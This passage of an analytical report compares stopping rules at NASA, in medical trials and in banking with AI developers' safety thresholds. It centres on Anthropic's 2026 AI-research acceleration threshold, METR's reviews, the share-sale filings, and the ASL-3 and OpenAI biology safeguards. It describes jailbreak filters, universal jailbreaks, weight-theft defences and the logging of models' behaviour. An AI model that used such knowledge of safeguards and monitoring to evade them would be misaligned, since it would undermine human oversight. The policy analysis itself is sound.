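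Better information may help somewhat. Pala and colleagues gave students bad news about a supermarket strategy the students had backed, and showed some of them a diagram of how the factors behind the company's results affected one another. Those students put in about €433,000 on average, compared with €624,000 for students who received no help. But the students had no careers at stake, and Pala and colleagues note that Boulding's team attributed its own result to managers distorting information to justify their earlier commitments.

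Liang found a stopping rule that backfired. Using a case adapted from the work of Boulding's group, Liang asked MBA students to decide whether a company should continue with a new car-emissions valve. Some had launched the valve themselves and others had taken it over. Half of each group were told that the valve had to hold at least 25 per cent of the market. After two years it held 23.75 per cent. In a follow-up with different students, the floor was 10 per cent and the valve's market share was 9.5 per cent. Students given the rule were told that the company should end the project if the valve fell short. The table shows the proportion of students who chose to continue.

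| Market share | Who decided | With a stopping rule | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75% (floor 25%) | The person who launched the valve | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75% (floor 25%) | A newcomer | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 9.5% (floor 10%) | The person who launched the valve | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5% (floor 10%) | A newcomer | 56% | 25% |

The valve had fallen below its floor, so everyone in the "with a stopping rule" column who continued was overriding the rule. Overall, 72.6 per cent of the students with a 25 per cent floor continued, against 50.8 per cent of those without one. Newcomers account for most of the gap. Without a rule, they were much more willing to stop than the people who had launched the valve, but with a rule, most of that difference disappeared. The differences among people who had launched the valve were small enough to be due to chance.

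Liang's explanation is that the students treated the floor as a target. The product had fallen far short of the company's original ambitions but had only just missed the floor, and students who knew about the floor rated its performance as less bad and its objective as more attainable than students who knew only the ambitions. Liang did not test a wide miss, which would presumably be harder to excuse, and the students, unlike Boulding's executives, did not have to commit themselves to the floor. Still, narrow misses are likely to be common in AI. If each new model improves modestly on the last, the first to cross a capability threshold may cross it only slightly, and staff may be tempted to treat it as almost within the limit.

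Evidence from working companies is more limited. Staw advised separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, and Dunegan found conditional support for this in a functioning organisation. Liang cites a study of product development by Sarangee and colleagues in which no team reported using a stopping rule to prevent escalation.

Pay can push managers the same way. *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* argues that a company that rewards managers for success encourages them to press on with weak products, even when the company should know demand will be low. If it also rewards them for stopping, success is worth less to them, so the company must either pay a still larger bonus for success or accept some bad products. Some executives have tried to change the incentive anyway. A former head of Eastman Kodak, quoted by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, called one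 abandoned project "the world's fastest failure" and counted a product team as a success when it rightly gave up.

### Challenger

NASA's space shuttle programme shows how an organisation can repeatedly override a safety limit through its own official procedures. The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had not designed the rings to withstand damage from that gas. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center examined the damage, noted that the joint had still held, and judged it safe to fly. A year later NASA listed the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and for which it could not count on a backup, but it continued the flights.

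Damage became more frequent from 1984. The engineers estimated how much of a ring the gas could erode before the seal failed, compared that with the worst erosion they had seen, and concluded that they had a safety margin. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, hot gas blew past a primary ring and left soot behind it. In April, gas burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying while a serious safety problem remained unresolved. He waived it for each of the next six flights. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's final flight had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

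NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, and Challenger's launch had already been postponed several times. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA in a conference call that cold would stiffen the rings and slow their sealing. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the estimated temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. Mulloy objected, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

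Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund and three other managers then recommended a launch, over their engineers' objections. The air temperature the next morning was 36°F (2°C). A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

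The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of the engineers' earlier decisions for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, whereas many people had concluded that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The managers had supported each decision to fly with tests and calculations and taken it through the required reviews. Each safe return then counted as evidence that the O-ring damage was tolerable, and the worst damage so far became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986 flying with damaged rings was routine, so the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that the joint was unsafe, and they had little data on the effect of temperature.

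The main criticism of Vaughan, made by the sociologist Charles Perrow in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, is that she attributes to culture what was an exercise of power. In his view, managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who knew better. The engineers' behaviour supports Perrow. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's specialists on the seals, at least, had not come to see the damage as normal. He warned his managers in writing six months before the launch that a failure could kill people, and he argued against launching the evening before.

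Vaughan's explanation seems better for the years of approvals, in which many of the same engineers took part, and Perrow's seems better for the final evening. A commitment with a fixed limit that nobody may recalculate after each success would therefore help against gradual drift, but it would do little against a manager who can overrule the people defending the limit.

### Trials that stop when they should

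Large medical trials offer the best evidence that an organisation can keep to a limit when a lot is at stake. The researchers running a trial have often spent years on it and may believe in the treatment, so in many trials they don't see the results as they come in. A separate monitoring board of doctors and statisticians reviews the data at intervals and recommends whether to continue, using a boundary chosen in advance.

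The boundary has to allow for repeated looks. A researcher who tests a useless drug once, at the usual threshold, has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference by luck. If the researcher tests it seven times as data accumulate and stops at the first apparent success, the chance rises to roughly 17 per cent. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as evidence builds up. For a trial with seven planned looks, the board considers stopping at look *k* if

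z > 2.063 × √(7/k)

where z is the difference between the two groups' death rates divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. A single test at the usual threshold would need a z of only 1.96.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, used this boundary. Its doctors gave either the drug propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people who had recently survived a heart attack.

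| Look | Boundary | Observed z |
|---|---|---|
| 1, May 1979 | 5.46 | 1.68 |
| 2, October 1979 | 3.86 | 2.24 |
| 3, March 1980 | 3.15 | 2.37 |
| 4, October 1980 | 2.73 | 2.30 |
| 5, April 1981 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| 6, October 1981 | 2.23 | 2.82 |

At four consecutive interim reviews, the results would have passed an ordinary significance test, but the board continued the trial each time because the results had not reached the stopping boundary. They crossed it at the sixth review. The board recommended stopping, and the institute ended the trial nine months early. By then 7.2 per cent of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8 per cent of those on the placebo.

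A stopping rule is fairly easy to obey when stopping means announcing that a drug works. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was a harder case, because doctors were already widely prescribing drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to prevent sudden death. In April 1989, on the monitoring board's advice, the trial stopped giving patients two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to those two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebos.

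Monitoring boards also use judgement. Before recommending a halt, the board of the propranolol trial considered whether the two groups had been alike at the start and whether the drug's side effects outweighed its benefit. Outsiders cannot always check how closely a board followed its rule. In 2005 Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, and about a third of the published reports did not indicate whether a stopping rule had informed the decision. Monitoring boards show that organisations can set limits and obey them, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often they do.

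### What separates the cases

The shuttle programme and the propranolol trial differed in who decided, what that person had at stake, how clear the limit was, and what happened when someone made an exception.

| | Challenger | Propranolol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the limit | The manager of the booster project | A monitoring board separate from the researchers |
| Stake in continuing | Responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly | Did not run the trial |
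| How clear the limit was | Engineers revised their view of acceptable damage as they saw more of it, and proposed a minimum temperature the night before launch | A number for each look |
| Record of exceptions | Waivers on file within the project, unknown to the officials who approved the launch | A published account of the result at every look |

All four differences would push the outcome in the same direction, so comparing the two cases cannot show which matters most. The experiments test some of them separately. Staw's students spent less on a failing division when someone else had chosen it, and Boulding, Morgan and Staelin got the largest improvement by bringing in a new decision-maker. Ownership of the project is therefore the best-supported of the four. If Biyalogorsky and colleagues are right about optimism, though, a newcomer with the same hopes for the product is a weaker safeguard.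 A monitoring board's members come from outside the research team, so they can recommend a halt without giving up a project of their own.

A clear numerical limit does not by itself make people stop. Most of Liang's students who had a floor of 25 per cent still chose to continue, although the floor was hard to misread. They faced no penalty and needed nobody's approval. A number seems to be most useful when someone who doesn't own the project applies it, because it leaves the owners less room to argue that the result is good enough.

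The case for recording exceptions rests mainly on the Challenger disaster. If Mulloy had needed a more senior official to sign each waiver, six in a row would have been hard to overlook. The closest experimental evidence is Simonson and Staw's finding that people escalate their commitment less when others will judge how they made the decision, but that finding failed to replicate.

By these measures, the first AI safety frameworks were closer to the shuttle programme than to the propranolol trial. The developers wrote their own thresholds, and the executives who applied them were also responsible for releasing models. Anthropic's rule that its board must approve changes and METR's rule that developers must disclose any use of an escape clause were steps towards the medical arrangement. Outside evaluators could provide more of the independence that a monitoring board has. But they would have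 a harder job, because a monitoring board can count deaths, while a developer's tests give only indirect evidence of how much harm a model could do.

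## Recognising the condition: measurement, ambiguity and who declares a threshold crossed

A developer can fail to recognise that a threshold has been crossed because its tests are inconclusive, or because the people who interpret the results would be worse off if they said it had been. Better tests would solve the first problem, but the second requires someone else to judge the results. Outsiders struggle to tell the two failures apart, since a developer that says it is unsure may be sincere or may be avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. Banking has a well-documented example of each failure.

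### Bank capital and loan covenants

In the 1980s American supervisors often gave failing savings banks more time, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a set of triggers that determine what supervisors must do as a bank's capital shrinks. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. A bank whose capital falls below the first trigger must submit a plan to rebuild it and must limit its growth. If the bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, supervisors normally have 90 days to close it or take control.

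Prompt corrective action faced its hardest test after 2007, when more than 300 insured banks failed in about four years and cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

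Capital is a lagging indicator because a bank's reported capital drops only when the bank books a loss, which can be long after it made the bad loan. By the time the ratio reached the trigger, much of the money had already been lost. The office recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would force them to act earlier.

Loan covenants show what happens when the party reporting a figure stands to lose if that figure crosses a threshold. A covenant is a borrower's promise to its lender, often to keep some financial figure above a floor. If the figure falls below the floor, the lender can demand early repayment or insist on tougher terms. *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) compared borrowers' reported net worth and current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) with their floors, quarter by quarter.

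If borrowers did not influence the figures, about as many should land just below the floor as just above it. Dichev and Skinner found unusually few just below and unusually many at the floor or just above. The pattern was stronger before a borrower's first breach, when it had most to lose. Borrowers still breached covenants in roughly 30 per cent of the loans, so the incentive changed some close results but did not hide every failure. Some managers may have met the floor by improving the business itself, for instance by cutting spending, and we cannot tell them apart from managers who adjusted the accounts from the clustering alone.

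Both failures can occur at the same institution. In May 2008 the California lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. A senior federal regulator let it include the money in its end-of-March accounts, which kept it in the highest capital category. IndyMac failed in July. The capital measure was already out of date, and both the bank and its supervisor preferred the higher reading.

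### Biology: tests that no longer discriminate

The main problem with AI developers' tests for biological danger is measurement. When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that a new model poses little risk. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, because a model may know a lot of biology and still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon. Anthropic called this uncertainty about risk the "zone of ambiguity".

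A worked example shows why passing a written test has become so uninformative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon, and that 99 per cent of models with that ability would pass the test. If only 10 per cent of harmless models would pass, a pass raises the probability to about 81 per cent. If 90 per cent of harmless models would pass, a pass raises it only to 32 per cent. In that second case, a failure would still be useful because it would cut the probability to about 4 per cent, but models this knowledgeable rarely fail.

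Laboratory trials come closer to the real question, but they are slow. Anthropic supported a large one and found its results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The delay mainly weakens reassuring results, because a new model may be dangerous even if the old one was not, whereas the successors of a dangerous model are probably dangerous too. A developer that releases a model every few months may therefore never get a reassuring result in time to use it.

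### Acting without an answer

A developer can act despite the ambiguity by putting safeguards in place whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic moved towards this standard in October 2024. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also gave up its fixed safety margin, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. In May 2025, it could not make the affirmative case for a new model, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

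Requiring a developer to act unless it can show that its model is safe improves the odds of catching a dangerous model. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because not knowing whether the model is safe costs it money. A developer that must act only on proof of danger saves money by staying ignorant.

How well the standard works depends on the price of the response. A developer that weighs costs and benefits should act when

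p > C / H

where p is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, C is the cost of the safeguard, and H is the harm the safeguard would prevent if the model does have it. Suppose H is 100 units. A filter that costs 1 unit is worth adding at any suspicion above 1 per cent, but a long halt that costs 50 units needs a suspicion above 50 per cent. Ambiguous tests can easily justify the filter and will seldom justify the halt, at least to the company that pays for it. Outsiders, who would suffer most of the harm, would put H much higher and accept a halt on weaker evidence.

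A developer that acts on precaution also has trouble persuading governments and rivals to follow, because it can tell them only that it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for others to act. The precautionary standard therefore protects users of that developer's models but does little to bring about the joint action that later thresholds are supposed to need.

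### The AI-research threshold

The most closely watched threshold of 2026 concerned the speed of AI research. If models accelerate that research, they help produce better models, which could accelerate it further. New dangers might then arrive faster than anyone could test for them or build safeguards. Anthropic replaced its earlier thresholds for this risk in February 2026 and revised the wording in April and July.

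In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
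- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

The July revision settled a dispute about whether to compare the pace of progress with its past pace or with what it would have been without AI. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the speed of research without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because a steady trend may simply continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

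### What a doubling amounts to

Developers measure AI progress in multiples, so doubling the rate does much more than double the result. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power for training and methods that are three times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold gain in effective scale. Twice that rate means fitting two ordinary years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

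An eighteenfold gain, which sounds like double, would be only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate (log 18 ÷ log 9).

Researchers would have to speed up by far more than a factor of two. If computing power still grows threefold, better methods must supply the other factor of 27, which is three ordinary years' worth of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the next step. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally in the standard economic model, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour. Combined with Anthropic's example, that gives

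overall pace = (1 + √L) / 2

where L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour and an overall pace of 1 is the ordinary one. A doubling requires L = 9. Cotra allowed for a range of 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration and guessed about 10 by November, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

Productivity figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed unless they are very large. By the same formula, doubling researchers' output would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.2. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though colleagues disagreed. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents' median estimate of the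 speed-up from AI tools was three times, but they put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had some doubts about even those figures. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff, which Cotra cites, put the gain from internal models at about 12 times, which would be enough to double the overall pace if correct.

### The February and August reports

Anthropic's policy requires it to say in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. The argument relied heavily on a survey of staff who used the model, but the survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at estimating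 the effects of using AI. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before then. It asked for evidence that would show a change sooner, similar to what the Government Accountability Office had asked of bank regulators. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. An updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make and repeated that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

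Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. By then Anthropic was measuring acceleration, and it concluded that the acceleration had not reached a doubling, though SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic stated that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing.

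METR also saw the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date.

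The public version's wording, "less than a factor of 2", fits both 1.97 and 1.2, so readers could not tell how close Anthropic was to a line that would have changed its obligations. The case resembles loan figures that fall just on the safe side of a covenant. A single close call does not prove bias, because honest measurements must sometimes fall there too. Dichev and Skinner could detect the clustering of loan figures only because they had a large sample.

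### How precisely can anyone measure it?

METR published a second study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its public version relied on AECI, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

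That interval is far too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. If we treat it as a rough probability distribution with its midpoint at 1.9, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the factor exceeded 2. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

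The table converts these factors into a year's growth in effective scale, starting from Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in an ordinary year. It assumes that the benchmark index rises in step with effective scale.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the old rate | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1 | 9 times |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 11 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 times |
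| METR's main estimate, October | 1.9 | 65 times |
| Derived from the private August report | 1.97 | 76 times |
| Threshold | 2 | 81 times |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 585 times |

The estimate also depends on which models the analyst can see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces its rise within weeks from at least 1.5, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7, and then to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. On released models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) notes that in early December Anthropic referred to an internal model that scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for the best publicly available model. Outsiders who follow only public releases will therefore recognise an acceleration later than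 the company does.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the policy's requirement that the trend be likely to build on itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of that evidence allowed several interpretations.

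Capability tests are becoming less useful as it becomes more urgent to know whether a threshold has been crossed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic revised its account of the threshold twice in fifteen days while preparing its first sale of shares to the public. A company that sells shares in the United States must first file a registration statement describing the risks of its business. Zinner is the source for the wording of the filings and of the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

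| Date | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
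| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed in current models. It removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold, and said it was still assessing the data and working out the implications.

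The system card and the filing can both be right, although they look contradictory. In the card, Anthropic assessed one model, and a model meets the threshold by itself only if it could replace the research staff, which Mythos 5.2 was not close to doing. In the filing, Anthropic assessed its pace across models, including ones it had not yet built. Mowshowitz (2026) did not accept this distinction. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he rejected the card's treatment of automated research and, in that section's title, accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

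### What the declaration required

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready would have brought a pause. The declaration of November 2026 did not. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits itself unilaterally only to the plans. At this threshold they are:

- to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
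- to log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- to test its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by examining their inner workings;
- to become better at finding jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes together;
- to publish its progress on these in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

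Several of these appear in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The recommendations for the industry are far more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, and that its own chief executive could not get around its internal controls.

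Anthropic still promises delays in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. If strong evidence shows that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Declaring that a model has crossed the threshold is not enough to trigger either delay, because each also requires evidence about other companies.

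When a developer declares a threshold met based on expectations, requirements tied to specific models may also not take effect. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers "highly capable" models, defined as those it concludes have crossed this threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met without naming any model that had crossed it. The review requirement might therefore not take effect until Anthropic names one, although its listed plans for the threshold include an outside review anyway.

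### Who decides, and what a yes would cost

The threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision about development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of these decisions afterwards. The trust can ask for an outside review, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. The same arrangement did badly in experiments on stopping rules, where people with a stake in a project judged whether it had failed.

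The measurements leave such a judge plenty of discretion, because someone must choose which models to include, where the period of ordinary progress ends and how to divide the credit between AI and everything else. METR got answers from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable choices it made. A company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold crossed could choose an analysis with a lower result and sincerely believe it, without falsifying anything.

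The incentive was probably weak in November, however, because the policy did not require a halt when the threshold was declared crossed. A halt would have come just before the company sold shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the declaration, describes an offer of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in all. Without a halt, the news may even have appealed to buyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

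Staying silent, by contrast, could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, because American securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its registration statement. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic made the declaration more because of its duty to investors than because of its safety policy. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a developer would declare a threshold crossed if doing so obliged it to stop.

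### A late declaration or an early one

Cotra thinks the declaration was overdue. After reading METR's public report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording supports this argument. Anthropic has to act when it observes or expects a doubling, and the private August report already implied a factor of 1.97. The pace was rising, and a slight further increase would have brought it to 2. The policy also requires only that AI's contribution be plausible, and Anthropic already believed in August that its models were helping to sustain the faster pace.

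If the crossing happened by 15 July, Anthropic declared it at least 118 days late. At a doubled pace, its models would have gained about as much in those 118 days as in eight months at the ordinary pace. That is roughly a fourfold increase in effective scale (81 raised to the power 118/365). Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed at most a fourfold increase between one round of tests and the next.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic declared the threshold crossed early. The best public estimate of the index was still below 2 in late October, and only 1.4 with other developers' models included. Most of the researchers who had seen the confidential evidence leaned against a crossing in July, and their view deserves more weight than that of people who saw only the public figures. Anthropic could have waited for new models to push the index past 2. It relied on a forecast instead, which avoided the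 bank-capital rules' mistake of using a lagging measure, since benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its forecast. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts about AI research have also been poor. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Both forecasts were too low, which makes a false alarm in November less likely.

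Much of the disagreement comes from the standard of proof. Anthropic acted on biology when it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but its policy on AI research requires a positive determination. METR's finding that a crossing by 15 July was plausible would have required Anthropic to respond in the summer under the biology standard, but Anthropic could reasonably wait under the standard it had written for AI research.

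Anthropic probably declared the threshold crossed early compared with the measured trend, but somewhat late compared with its policy's promise to act on expectations. An unbiased reader who saw a figure of 1.97 and rising should have expected a doubling by August, unless they doubted that AI was responsible. The delay was therefore at most about four months if METR's date is the earliest plausible one, and there may have been no delay if the researchers who leaned the other way were right. Anthropic recognised the condition while outside researchers were examining its data and a share sale was under way. The evidence could have supported either answer, and declaring the threshold crossed did not stop any work.

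## Carrying out the response: what developers did after thresholds were declared

Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 did not lead to a halt, because its policy no longer required one. Developers had declared or suspected several earlier threshold crossings under stricter promises, which called for filters, stronger security and, in one case, a stop to development. They nearly always responded in some way, but it is disputed whether they did everything they had promised.

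### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards active. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its policy required these safeguards for any model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most attackers.

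Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 but never established that the model met the condition. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was still well below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the safeguards to its next leading model whether or not the tests showed a need, partly to find faults in them before anyone depended on them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers told Anthropic it was unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't meet the condition.

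The main protection against misuse was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic sorted possible requests into those that were forbidden, those that were harmless, and those that could be legitimate but were relevant to weapons. It generated artificial examples of each kind and trained separate language models on them. These models read users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons.

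The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably defeat the safeguards on one question after another. Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need help over a long period, so Anthropic worried less about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. It also ran slower checks on past conversations, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and aimed to block new ones within days or weeks.

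Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access them. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to be caught.

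Anthropic later reported that it had met the standard "at reasonable costs". Several things kept the cost down:

- The filters block a narrow range of content and, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* puts it, add "only moderate compute overhead".
- Most of the security controls were already standard practice at other careful companies.
- The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security, and Anthropic met this with 5.2 per cent, counting "security-adjacent" roles.
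- The standard left out the most dangerous attackers, including state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and, after a change to the policy that same month, insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.

Anthropic had also published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. This is the clearest case of a conditional safety commitment taking effect. The company suspected before release that the condition had been met, and it had both the filters and the weight security in place at release. But Anthropic itself judged whether they were strong enough, and its testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it said it knew how to fix. We also can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if the filters had not been ready.

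### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI did much the same two months later. Its Preparedness Framework by then had two main levels, High and Critical. The High level in biology, like Anthropic's threshold, concerns help for people without expert training. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching that level. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it deployed as High in biology, with two-stage filters. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then determined whether the user could see the answer.

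By early 2026 OpenAI was routinely treating its new models as High in biology, although the test results were still mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its recent models all did better than the typical expert at solving problems in virology experiments, but worse at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures. Like Anthropic, OpenAI responded despite the uncertainty because the response was manageable.

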